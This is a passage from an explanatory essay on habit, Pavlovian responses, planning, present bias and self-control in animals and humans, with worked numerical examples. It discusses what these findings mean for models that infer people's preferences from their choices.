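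With μ at 5, the simulated pigeon holds back about 95% of the time when ω is 0.2, but only about 40% when ω is 0.8. The rate stays above zero because the pull weakens as the pigeon loses food and the key comes to predict less of it. An observer who applied the Boltzmann rule to the pigeon's choices at the higher ω would infer that it slightly preferred no food to food.

Dayan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a person on the way to work makes a detour for a cream bun, or chooses a route that passes the bakery. Guitart-Masip and colleagues found a small effect of this general kind in gambling choices. Their participants first learned to associate certain abstract pictures with winning or losing money. They then chose between a gamble and a sure payment of equal expected value, with one of the pictures displayed behind the sure payment. The pictures did not affect the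 payoffs, but participants chose the sure payment more often with a winning picture behind it than with a losing one. In the brain-scanning experiment, the effect appeared only in the last of three sessions, and for many participants the fitted model predicted choices hardly better than chance.

A Pavlovian response can also depend on an outcome's current value. O'Doherty and colleagues note that some of these responses change immediately after the outcome is devalued, before the animal has met the cue and the outcome together again. The responses are Pavlovian because the cue triggers them whether or not they achieve anything.

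### Why a brain would run several systems

Planning takes a lot of computation. A traveller with three options at each of ten junctions has 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, routes to compare. She could consider only a few of them, a method called pruning, but she might then miss the best one. Looking up a stored value takes a single step, no matter how long the route is.

Stored values need many experiences to become accurate. A planner who learns that a road has closed can immediately revise the value of every route that uses it, but a habitual traveller may have to run into the closure repeatedly before her stored values for the turns leading to it change.

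Pavlovian responses spare an animal from having to learn what to do. An animal that had to learn by trial and error to flee from predators might not survive its first encounter with one. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe these responses as powerful but inflexible, and helpful, neutral or harmful depending on the circumstances.

O'Doherty and colleagues think it unlikely that the older systems are just leftovers, with planning added on top, because running several systems would be wasteful if it brought no benefit.

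The systems can also work together. Reinforcement learning programs often search a few steps ahead and then use stored values for everything beyond them. A person planning a holiday might likewise compare flights in detail and rely on an old liking for beaches to judge the destination. Her choice would be partly goal-directed but could still depend on a value she hasn't reconsidered for years.

### How the systems might share control

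Daw and colleagues (2005) propose that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain about an action's value. Each system estimates the value and produces a variance, which measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. If planning values a lever press at 0.5 with a variance of 0.03, and the stored value is 0.9 with a variance of 0.01, the animal acts on 0.9. This uncertainty is different from risk, since a coin toss is risky even for someone who is certain the coin is fair.

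This proposal accounts for the main results of the devaluation experiments. Planning is more accurate early in training because it makes better use of limited experience. With long training the stored values become accurate too, while each step of a search still adds some computational error. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, so it eventually becomes habitual, but the food tray is only one step away, so planning remains more accurate there. When there are two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which favours planning.

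Simulations reproduced all of these patterns, though Daw and colleagues aimed to match their direction, not the exact numbers. They also acknowledge limited evidence of how the brain would carry out the comparison. The rule itself also has a weakness. The variance of a stored value reflects past presses, which poisoning the cheese doesn't change, so the habit can be in control because it still looks reliable after it has become wrong.

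Kool and colleagues propose that people plan only when they expect the extra reward to exceed what they could gain by using the time and attention that planning takes for something else. If planning would earn 0.9 and habit 0.7, planning is worthwhile when the other use would earn 0.1 but not when it would earn 0.3. They cite experiments in which people avoided mentally demanding tasks unless they were paid enough, and one in which people who had to hold numbers in memory relied more on habit.

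The two proposals make different predictions about the effect of raising the stakes. Doubling every reward would enlarge the errors of both systems equally, so it wouldn't change which one is more certain, but it would make planning more worth the effort. The most widely used laboratory task for separating planning from habit in people is poorly suited to testing this. Kool and colleagues found that planning earned no more reward than habit in the original version, either in simulations or in an experiment. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, in *Deciding How To Decide* (2015), see a similar trade-off between an easy default and a more demanding calculation in many problems of self-control, including conflicts between Pavlovian responses and learned actions.

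If the cost–benefit account is right, a habitual choice isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who buys the same toothpaste every month may be making sensible use of her attention, and a preference model would lose little accuracy by assuming that the purchase reflects what she values. That assumption is less safe when someone makes a costly choice while rushed or distracted.

### One utility function, conflicting choices

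Dayan writes in his chapter that the three systems can produce quite different choices even if they "share a single, Platonic, utility function for outcomes", meaning one set of facts about what each outcome is worth to the animal. Different choices therefore don't show that each system has its own desires. For the rat, cheese was worth 1 and is now worth −1. Planning uses the new value, the habitual system's stored value still reflects the old one, and a Pavlovian response to the smell of cheese may draw the rat towards it regardless.

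A conflict between systems therefore does not by itself show that a person has conflicting values. The donut buyer might place the same low value on a donut throughout the day and still walk into the bakery at four out of habit. A model that assigned her one utility function for planning and another for habit could fit her purchases well, but the second function might describe only the lag in her learning.

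Dayan holds that the model-based system "comes closest to being Platonically appropriate", since it uses current utilities. Muehlhauser adds that researchers don't yet know whether this system uses anything like a coherent utility function. Even if it does, planning takes the utilities as given. Frankfurt's wanton, for example, acts in a goal-directed way when he reasons carefully about how to get his next dose, but he doesn't endorse the desire that moves him.

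### The difference from system 1 and system 2

*Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Daniel Kahneman, 2011) popularised a simpler division between a fast, intuitive system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. Habits and Pavlovian responses would both belong to system 1, but they need different remedies. A rat that presses a lever out of habit will eventually stop after enough bad meals, whereas pigeons keep pecking a key even though pecking loses them food.

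Some two-system theories in economics also give the systems different goals. In George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue's version, which Dayan and colleagues discuss, an affective system values only short-term outcomes, while a deliberative system also values long-term ones. Daw and colleagues (2005) reject this difference in goals for habits and plans, which they describe as pursuing "identical rational ends" by different methods. Dayan and colleagues extend the argument to Pavlovian responses, which can look short-sighted simply because approach takes an animal to whatever is nearby. They don't claim that this explains all impatience, since people also discount the future unevenly in hypothetical choices, where there is nothing to approach.

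Goal-directed planning can also be driven by emotion or appetite. A hungry person might think of a restaurant, check that it is open and work out the quickest way there. If she eats on the way, her plan will change at once, but if she usually stops at that restaurant out of habit, she might still go in.

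## How far habits can be told apart from planning in people

A person who stops at the same restaurant every Friday may be planning her evening or following a habit. A preference model that gives more weight to planned choices than to habitual ones has to tell the two apart. Psychologists can show that a rat's lever pressing has become a habit. They have had far more trouble showing this kind of change in people, even in laboratories where they control what participants learn and how long they practise.

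### Evidence from rats

Studies of brain damage made the distinction between habits and plans credible. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum remain sensitive to devaluation, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex do not. Both results would be hard to explain if rats had only one system for choosing actions and damage could only weaken it. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues, 2016) also links goal-directed behaviour to the dorsomedial striatum, which lies beside the dorsolateral region linked to habits.

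Researchers can't damage the striatum of healthy volunteers, so most human studies have to infer from behaviour whether habit or planning is in control. The devaluation test can't distinguish a strong habit from poor planning, because either can keep someone working for an outcome that has become worthless. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often continue to respond after devaluation. An early interpretation was that they form habits unusually fast. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, think it more likely that their habits are ordinary and their planning is too weak to override them.

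### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, introduced a task that measures the influences of habit and planning at once. On each trial, the participant first picks one of two symbols, A or B. The computer then shows one of two other pairs of symbols, called the pink pair and the blue pair here. Symbol A leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and to the blue pair 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. The participant picks a symbol from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the participant has to keep learning.

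Suppose a participant picks A, lands on the blue pair against the odds, and wins. A habit would make her pick A again, because picking A ended in a reward. If she plans, she will switch to B, because B is more likely to lead back to the blue pair.

The numbers are easy to work through. Let the best symbol in each pair start with a value of 0.5, and let the learning rate be 0.2. The win raises the blue symbol's value to 0.6. Planning then gives these values for the first choice:

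$$V(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$$

$$V(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.57$$

In the simplest habitual learner, the win raises the stored value of A itself from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.5. Across the four possible combinations, the two strategies push the next first choice in these directions:

| Last trial | Habit | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
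| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as expected from habit, but the effect depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as expected from planning. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that computes both sets of values and takes their weighted average. The median weight was 61% on the stored values and 39% on the planned ones. In the example above, these weights give A a value of about 0.57 and B about 0.53, so a typical participant would lean towards A, though less strongly than from habit alone.

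These weights describe how much each set of values influences a person's choices over a whole session. They don't mean that 61% of her choices were habits. Habit and planning favour different symbols only after rare transitions, which make up about 60 of the 201 trials. After the other 140 or so, they favour the same symbol, so an observer can't tell which produced the choice. Few everyday choices follow anything as informative as a rare transition.

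### Habits and misunderstandings

Some of the apparent habit in the two-stage task may come from people who are planning but have misunderstood the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated players who always planned but had a false belief about the task. One believed that a certain first symbol was unlucky and halved the value of whatever came next. The standard analysis classified this player as partly habitual.

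They then gave 45 real participants a story in place of the usual abstract instructions. The story, about either a magic carpet or a spaceship, gave a reason for the rare transitions. The median weight on planning was 0.76 for the carpet and 0.79 for the spaceship, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. The published paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), concludes that people with detailed instructions show little, if any, simple model-free influence.

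That conclusion may be too strong. When another team gave 59 students the carpet story, it again found a mixture, even after excluding everyone who failed a comprehension question. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, began without explaining the task's structure. In the first session of 300 trials, their 67 healthy volunteers simply repeated choices that had been rewarded. By the third session, only 10 showed detectable planning. Explaining the structure then strongly increased planning. Three models of people who plan with mistaken beliefs all fitted the choices before the explanation worse than the standard models did.

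The volunteers had learned more than their choices showed. Even in the first session, they pressed the second key faster after a common transition (399 milliseconds on average) than after a rare one (514 milliseconds), so they were already preparing for the more likely outcome. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a similar gap between knowledge and choice by recording how people moved a computer mouse. A person can therefore know, in some sense, how the world works without using that knowledge to choose.

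A preference model would face the same ambiguity outside the laboratory. A commuter who keeps taking a slow road may be following a habit, or she may not know that a faster road has opened. Telling her about the new road would help separate these explanations, because a mistaken plan should change quickly once she knows. But if she changes her route the next morning, she might still have had a habit that she overrode once she had a reason to.

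### Five failed attempts to train a habit

The two-step task isn't designed to build a habit through long practice, and extra practice on it may not do much to build one. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports little shift in that balance after training on the task. A more direct approach is to have people repeat an action many times and then devalue its outcome.

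In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues tested whether longer training produces habits in 31 people. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, ate one of the snacks until they had had enough, and then could press again. Those with one day of training pressed less for the snack they were tired of, but this difference was weaker in those with three days. Until 2018, this was the only published experiment in which longer training had produced a habit in people, as measured by this kind of devaluation test.

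Between 2011 and 2016, de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the same effect and failed each time. Their last two attempts closely followed Tricomi's procedure.

| Participants | Action and outcome | Training compared | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 2 or 33 trials per cue | Disconnect the shock to one wrist |
| 72 | Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | Remove one earpiece |
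| 43 | Press a key to win coins | 32 or 160 trials per cue | Make some coins cost points |
| 64 | Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | Eat one snack until full |
| 51 | Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | Eat one snack until full |

People adjusted well to devaluation no matter how long they had practised. In the shock experiment, they cut their responses by 74% on the disconnected side and by 2% on the other. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training. The group with 48 trials per cue seemed somewhat less sensitive to devaluation than the group with four, but the group with 96 trials did not.

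The participants may still have had habits, since they sometimes responded for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially in the snack experiments. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. De Wit's team also reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack, which may have kept them thinking about the goal. Tricomi's participants heard this only on the first day, which was the day of the test for the one-day group but two days before it for the three-day group. The original result could therefore partly reflect how recently participants had heard the instruction.

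Habits outside the laboratory may be stronger. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict what they ate in a meeting room. The familiar setting seems to have mattered more than the taste. Eating at the cinema is closer than a laboratory task to the choices a preference model has to interpret. However, the experiment relied on people's own reports of their habits, and people have limited insight into what they do automatically.

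A 2023 study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, trained people in everyday life with a mobile phone game. It reports that longer training made players less sensitive to devaluation, but that the most engaged players, who trained the most and won the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. A builder who labelled an app's heaviest users as its most habitual could therefore be wrong about many of them.

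Researchers still disagree about what such tests detect. In an outcome devaluation test, a person may keep responding because she still wants the outcome a little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Another test reverses the link between action and outcome, so that responding prevents the reward. A person acting from habit should keep responding anyway, but Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test doesn't detect trained habits.

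### Habits under time pressure

One explanation for the failures is that people form habits but can usually stop themselves from acting on them. If so, the habits should appear when people have no time to stop themselves. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an experiment described in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*.

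Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other practised only until they knew the pairs, which took about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures. When people had to answer very quickly, the long-practice group pressed the old key more often than the other group. When people had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

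This is some of the best evidence that practice builds habits in people, and it gives model builders a possible clue, because apps record how quickly people tap. But speed alone is ambiguous, since someone might tap a song at once because she loves it or because her thumb usually goes there. The laboratory habit also linked a picture to a finger movement, and it could go undetected when people had about half a second more and chose correctly. Deciding to buy a donut takes longer than that, so this finding can't establish whether the purchase was habitual.

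The result also depends on the test. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with the swapped-key method and found that they gave different results under time constraints. After devaluation, a person has to hold back a response, whereas after a swap she has to replace one response with another, and these seem to be different skills. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) had 60 people perform practised sequences while pursuing goals that sometimes matched the sequence and sometimes conflicted with it. Measuring how habits and goals both influence the same actions is probably more realistic than sorting whole actions into habits and plans, since someone can decide to drive to work and then make most of the turns automatically.

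### Agreement between tests and reliability

If the two-step task and the devaluation test measure the same habits, people who look habitual in one should look habitual in the other. Sjoerds and colleagues checked this with a *slips-of-action* test. Participants learned which key to press for each of six animal pictures, and each correct press earned a different animal worth points. The researchers then told them that two of the rewards were now worthless, and showed each picture for a second. Pressing for a worthless reward counted as a slip. The 28 participants responded to 82% of the pictures that still led to a valuable reward, and slipped on 16% of the others.

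The researchers removed three people who seemed not to have followed the task and compared the scores of the remaining 25. Those who planned more in the two-step task were also more sensitive to devaluation, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A straight line fitted to the same scores explained only about 6% of the variation. The correlation came mainly from correct responses for valuable rewards, and planning was not significantly linked to the number of slips. Visual memory may account for part of the relationship, since people with better memories tended to do well on both tasks.

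By contrast, the two-step task's measure of habit, the model-free score, had no significant relationship with sensitivity to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues cite two further studies in which planning scores predicted how people responded to devaluation and model-free scores did not. In the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour. So there is modest evidence that different tasks measure a shared ability to plan, but little evidence that they measure a shared tendency to form habits.

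A label for a person also has to be stable over time. If scores from two sessions correlated at 0.5, we would expect someone who scored two standard deviations above average in the first session to score only one above average in the second. Shahar, Hauser and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task*, examined how stable the two-step measures are, both within a session and over time. To improve reliability, they modeled reaction times as well as choices. This makes sense because so few trials distinguish the two strategies, but a builder working from purchase records usually has no reaction times to add.

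The tests are more useful for comparing groups or conditions than for judging individuals. An experimenter can show that time pressure makes habits more visible on average without knowing which of a participant's key presses were habitual. A preference model that used a person's test score to discount their choices would need the score to be much more precise than the published evidence supports.

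### Habits without stored values

Model-free scores are measures of habit only if habits store values. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig give a mathematical form to the rival view that habits are only repetition. Each action has a habit strength *H*, which changes every time the person makes a choice:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(c - H)$$

Here *c* is 1 if the person chose that action and 0 if they didn't, and α sets how fast the habit changes. The rule doesn't include reward. With α at 0.1, thirty presses of a lever bring *H* to 0.96. The model-free rule gave the same number for thirty presses rewarded with cheese worth 1, but *H* would still reach 0.96 if the cheese were worth 0.1 or nothing.

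Once the cheese is poisoned, the stored value of pressing the lever falls with every bad meal. The strength of a habit instead rises slightly with every further press and falls only when the rat does something else, so the rat needs its goal-directed system to break the habit. Habits are usually useful because this system first selects rewarding actions, which repetition then makes automatic.

This view would explain why model-free scores are so weakly related to devaluation, since those scores measure the effect of reward. Participants in the original two-step experiment also tended to repeat their first choice whether or not they had won, which a value-free habit would produce. The evidence is indirect, though, because a person might repeat a choice for many reasons, including boredom, and a tendency to repeat the last trial's choice is very different from a habit built up over years.

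Experiments on mice suggest a possible mechanism for how habits form. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to move left or right depending on a sound. They found that dopamine activity in the tail of the striatum reflected how unexpected a movement was, whereas the reward prediction error reflects how unexpected a reward is. By manipulating the movement signal, they showed that it strengthened repeated links between sounds and movements. In their models, this signal could not teach the mice which movement was rewarded, only consolidate associations that the reward signal had helped to establish. The mouse brain therefore seems to learn from both reward and repetition, but nobody has shown how much each contributes to a person's choices, such as eating a donut in the afternoon.

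### What a repeated choice is evidence of

If habits store values, a habitual choice is out-of-date evidence of what a person wants. The donut buyer's habit might date from when she was training for a marathon and had no reason to worry about sugar. A model could still learn from it if the builder could estimate when she acquired the habit and what has changed since.

If habits store only repetition, a person's hundredth donut purchase adds much less evidence about her preferences than her first few did. She may have bought those because she liked donuts, or because the bakery was the only shop near her old office. If location was the reason, counting every purchase as separate evidence of preference would wrongly suggest that she has a strong taste for donuts.

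A builder can add repetition to the Boltzmann rule, with a parameter κ for its strength. The log odds of choosing a donut over an apple are then

$$\ln\frac{P(d)}{P(a)} = \beta\,[U(d) - U(a)] + \kappa\,[H(d) - H(a)]$$

One person bought a donut on 88 afternoons out of 100, which gives log odds of about 2 in favor of the donut. With β at 2 and repetition ignored, she values the donut one unit of utility more than the apple. Once her habits have settled, the habit strengths will be close to the choice frequencies, 0.88 and 0.12. If κ is 2, repetition accounts for about 1.5 of the log odds, and the donut is only 0.24 units ahead. If κ is 3, repetition accounts for more than all of the log odds, and the apple is 0.14 units ahead. A run of donuts early on, perhaps while the shop had no apples, could have started the pattern.

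To estimate κ, the builder needs occasions when the habit is weak or circumstances have changed. The first weeks in a new office would be useful, because the person has no history with the shops there. If she starts buying apples, the old purchases were probably a poor guide to her preferences, though the new shop may simply sell better apples.

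## Impatience, self-control and craving

Someone who walks past a bakery for the first time can't have a habit of stopping there, yet she may still buy a donut and regret it. Most people would call this an impulse, a word that covers at least three things. She may give the pleasure extra weight because it is available now. She may care about her health but give it too little weight while choosing. Or the smell may make her crave the donut out of proportion to how much she will enjoy it.

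Researchers study impatience as present bias and craving as "wanting". Some neuroscientists have proposed that impatience comes from a separate impulsive system in the brain. If they were right, someone modeling a person's reflective values could simply give less weight to whatever that system chose.

### Present bias

Present bias is extra weight on immediate rewards that makes a person reverse earlier plans. The usual way to model it, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, makes one change to exponential discounting. An immediate reward of size *u* counts in full, while a reward *t* days away is worth

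$$V = b\,\gamma^{t}\,u$$

Here γ is the ordinary discount factor. The new parameter *b*, between 0 and 1, shrinks every delayed reward by the same proportion, however long the delay. Economists usually write β and δ for *b* and γ, and call this the beta–delta model. Their β is unrelated to the sensitivity in the Boltzmann rule.

Take the person who has to choose between $100 and $110 a day later, and suppose that *b* is 0.8 and γ is 0.999. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 to her, and the $110 is worth

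$$0.8 \times 0.999 \times 110 = 87.9$$

She takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, their values are

$$0.8 \times 0.999^{30} \times 100 = 77.6$$

$$0.8 \times 0.999^{31} \times 110 = 85.3$$

Now she plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day the $100 becomes immediate and its value jumps from about 80 to 100, so she changes her mind. With this γ, any *b* below about 0.91 produces the reversal. With *b* at 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting and she keeps to her plan.

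Hyperbolic discounting produces the same change of mind with one smooth curve, without a special weight on today. It divides a reward by 1 + *kD*, where *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience. With *k* at 0.12, $110 tomorrow is worth about $98 today, so the person takes the $100 today. When the two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth about $21.70 and $23.30, so she plans to wait for the larger one.

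Economists have often explained such reversals as a conflict between an impatient self and a patient one. Since a single discount curve can also produce them, a reversal alone is not evidence of two selves.

### The search for an impulsive system

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen proposed that the two parameters of the beta–delta model correspond to two systems in the brain. They scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the smaller one was available that day, in two weeks or in a month.

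The ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and a few other regions were more active when one option was money that day. Parts of the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were equally active whatever the delay. When people turned down immediate money, these parts were more active than the first group of regions. McClure and colleagues concluded that the first group drives short-run impatience and that the lateral prefrontal cortex supports patience. *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended the finding to thirsty people choosing between drinks of juice or water over delays of minutes.

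The results have another explanation. People usually value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so a region that tracked the value of every reward would also be more active when money was available that day. Kable and Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, ran an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. Ten people in a scanner chose between $20 now and a larger sum later. The larger sum varied from $20.25 to $110 and the delay from six hours to six months, but the $20 never changed. A region that valued only immediate rewards should therefore have responded the same way on every trial.

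Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose with the size of the delayed sum and fell as the delay grew. McClure and colleagues had assigned these regions to the impulsive system.

Kable and Glimcher also compared each person's brain activity with how steeply that person discounted delayed rewards. The participants differed widely. The most patient preferred $21 in a month to $20 now, while the most impulsive preferred $20 now to $68 in a month. If a person's choices were a compromise between an impulsive region and a patient one, the impulsive region should discount more steeply than the person does. On average, though, the discount rates estimated from brain activity were no steeper than those estimated from choices.

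The match between choices and brain activity was loose for individuals. One participant's choices implied a discount rate (*k*) of 0.0042, while the estimates from three regions of that person's brain were 0.0052, 0.0010 and 0.0099. Kable and Glimcher also did not scan two of their twelve volunteers because their preferences were unstable. Excluding them made the analysis possible, but a theory of inner conflict is most plausible for people with unstable preferences.

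### Impatience without reversal

Kable and Glimcher's scanning experiment always included an immediate reward, so it could not show what happens when every reward is delayed. Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) tested this case with a new group of people in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*. Some choices again offered $20 now, while in others they added 60 days to both options.

Suppose someone with a daily *k* of 0.01 chooses between $20 and a payment of $25 that comes 30 days later. If the $20 is available now, the $25 is worth 25 / 1.3, or about $19.23, and she takes the $20. If both payments are delayed by another 60 days, ordinary hyperbolic discounting makes the $20 worth $12.50 and the $25 worth about $13.16, so she should switch to waiting for the $25.

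The participants did not become more patient in this way. The same curve fitted a person's immediate and delayed choices, as long as the researchers measured the delay from the earliest payment on offer. The person in the example would take the $20 in both cases. Glimcher and colleagues describe this as a preference for getting money "as soon as possible", whether in minutes or in months. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making* (Kable and Glimcher, 2010), the same brain regions tracked the value of immediate and delayed rewards.

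This result is a reason for caution when correcting for present bias. A person who follows the "as soon as possible" rule is impatient, but she doesn't reverse her choice between two payments as they get closer. An observer who saw only her immediate choices could easily conclude that she had given in to temptation, even though she would have made the same choice two months in advance.

Some evidence still suggests that immediacy has a special effect. *Behavioral and Neural Evidence of Incentive Bias for Immediate Rewards* (Luo, Ainslie and colleagues, 2009) reported that immediate rewards motivated people more than delayed rewards that they valued equally when choosing. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people sorted rewards by delay without choosing between them. They responded faster to immediate rewards, and activity in their medial prefrontal cortex and striatum did not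 differ between delays of 10 and 100 days. But people may have ignored the length of the delay, since nothing depended on it.

The meta-analysis *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* compared experiments on impulsive choices with experiments on subjective value. It found activity in largely the same regions for both, and no region that was consistently active when people chose to wait. The case for a distinct impulsive system is therefore weak, and a builder can't treat activity in the striatum as a sign that a choice was a lapse.

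A single value signal in the brain does not show that a choice was considered. Kable and Glimcher looked for brain activity that matched the values implied by people's choices. If someone's choices include lapses, a signal that matches those choices will reflect the lapses too. This also limits what anyone could learn about a person's values from brain scans.

### Self-control as a matter of weights

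Dieters may most enjoy the foods they are trying to avoid, a conflict that involves no choice between payment dates. In *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned people who said they were dieting. Participants first rated 50 foods for taste and for health. The researchers then picked a food each participant had rated neutral on both, and asked them to choose between it and each of the other foods. They carried out one of these choices at random, so any choice might count.

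Nineteen of the participants, whom Hare and colleagues called self-controllers, rejected most of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy. Another 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, rose with how strongly the person preferred to eat the food on offer. This activity reflected both taste and health in the self-controllers, but only taste in the other group.

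The difference between the groups is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people by whether health affected their choices. A signal that tracks choices was bound to reflect health more in the group whose choices health affected. The experiment's new finding is that health appeared in the same signal as taste instead of in a competing one.

The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC), which McClure and colleagues had placed in their patient system, was more active when people resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. If it were calculating a separate, more prudent value, its activity should have followed the health ratings, but it did not. Hare and colleagues propose that the DLPFC changes how much health counts in the vmPFC's signal, though the connection they found between the two regions was a correlation and ran through a third region.

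A simple formula expresses the idea. Let *T* be a food's taste rating and *H* its health rating, and let each have a weight:

$$V = w_T\,T + w_H\,H$$

Suppose a donut scores 2 for taste and −2 for health, and the neutral food is worth 0. With weights of 1 on taste and 0.2 on health, the donut is worth 1.6, so the person eats it. If the weight on health rises to 1.2, the donut is worth −0.4, so she turns it down. The same change raises the value of an apple that scores 1 for taste and 2 for health from 1.4 to 3.4.

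The self-controllers in the experiment ate more of the foods that were both tasty and healthy, such as the apple, and fewer of the tasty but unhealthy ones. In this formula, a higher weight on health explains both differences. A theory in which self-control only restrains temptation would not explain why they ate more of the tasty, healthy foods.

The two-selves theory also gives a builder only two candidates for the person's values, and both may be wrong. A pleasure-seeking self would eat every donut, and a prudent self might never eat one. With weights, the builder can represent someone who thinks a donut is worth eating only on Fridays, when it is especially good.

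### Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex

Brain scans alone can't show that the lateral prefrontal cortex helps people resist temptation, because its activity might be a by-product of resisting. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) tested whether the region plays this role by temporarily disrupting it with magnetic pulses. One group received the pulses on the left side of the head, another received them on the right, and a third received a sham treatment.

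People with disruption on the left chose immediate rewards more often than the other groups did. *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*, an article on the news site Live Science, gives the example of $20 today or $30 in two weeks. When both rewards lay in the future, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four, the groups did not really differ.

The pulses changed participants' choices between immediate and delayed rewards, but not how they valued those rewards when the researchers asked. The rewards themselves were also unchanged, so for a preference model, the extra choices of immediate money are poor evidence that participants valued it more.

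This finding does not fit well with Hare and colleagues' proposal. If the lateral prefrontal cortex works by changing the value of each option, disrupting it should change people's judgements of value too. Perhaps judging a reward doesn't tempt people the way being offered it does. Or perhaps the region has a different function when the choice is about money instead of food.

Patience also has other sources. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* concludes from a brain stimulation experiment that this region, which lies further back in the brain, helps people wait by strengthening their focus on their own future. A person who picks the smaller reward may therefore have failed to imagine the later one, without struggling against temptation. Helping her picture the later reward would reveal more about her values than assuming that she lost a struggle.

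### When taste and health enter a choice

The formula for weights leaves out time. In 2015, Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues asked people to choose between foods by moving a computer mouse, and used the path of the mouse to estimate when taste and health began to affect each choice. On average, taste began to affect choices about 200 milliseconds before health did. People whose choices reflected health sooner, relative to taste, tended to show more self-control.

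A head start of this kind can decide a choice. Suppose a person's leaning for or against a donut builds up until it is strong enough to act on. Taste adds 2 units a second to her leaning towards the donut. Health subtracts 3 units a second but starts 0.2 seconds later. Her leaning reaches 0.4 units before health begins to count, then falls by 1 unit a second and turns negative 0.6 seconds after taste began to count.

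If a leaning of 0.3 is enough for her to act, she takes the donut after 0.15 seconds, before its effect on her health has counted at all. If she needs a leaning of 0.5, she never leans that far towards the donut, and turns it down after 1.1 seconds. Health has the larger weight in both cases.

In the timing model, the person had the same weights on both occasions but stopped earlier on the first. In the two-selves theory, the impulsive self won on the first occasion and the prudent self on the second. Unlike the two-selves theory, the timing model also predicts that making people wait before they choose, or showing them the health information first, should help even if their weights stay the same. A builder who ignored timing would take a hurried choice as proof that the person cares little about health.

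It is less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. Buying a donut takes minutes, so a delay of a fifth of a second matters little. But slower versions of the same problem are plausible. The pleasure of eating a donut comes to mind as soon as the buyer sees it, but she may not think of the harm to her health until she is walking home.

Weights and timing also describe how a person chooses, not how she thinks she should choose. Hare and colleagues could call some choices failures of self-control because their participants were on diets and presumably wanted health to count. In someone with no such aim, the same choices might reflect a considered preference for cake. A person recovering from anorexia may give calories much more weight than she thinks she should. A builder who treated her restraint as her reflective choice would reinforce her illness.

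### "Wanting" and "liking"

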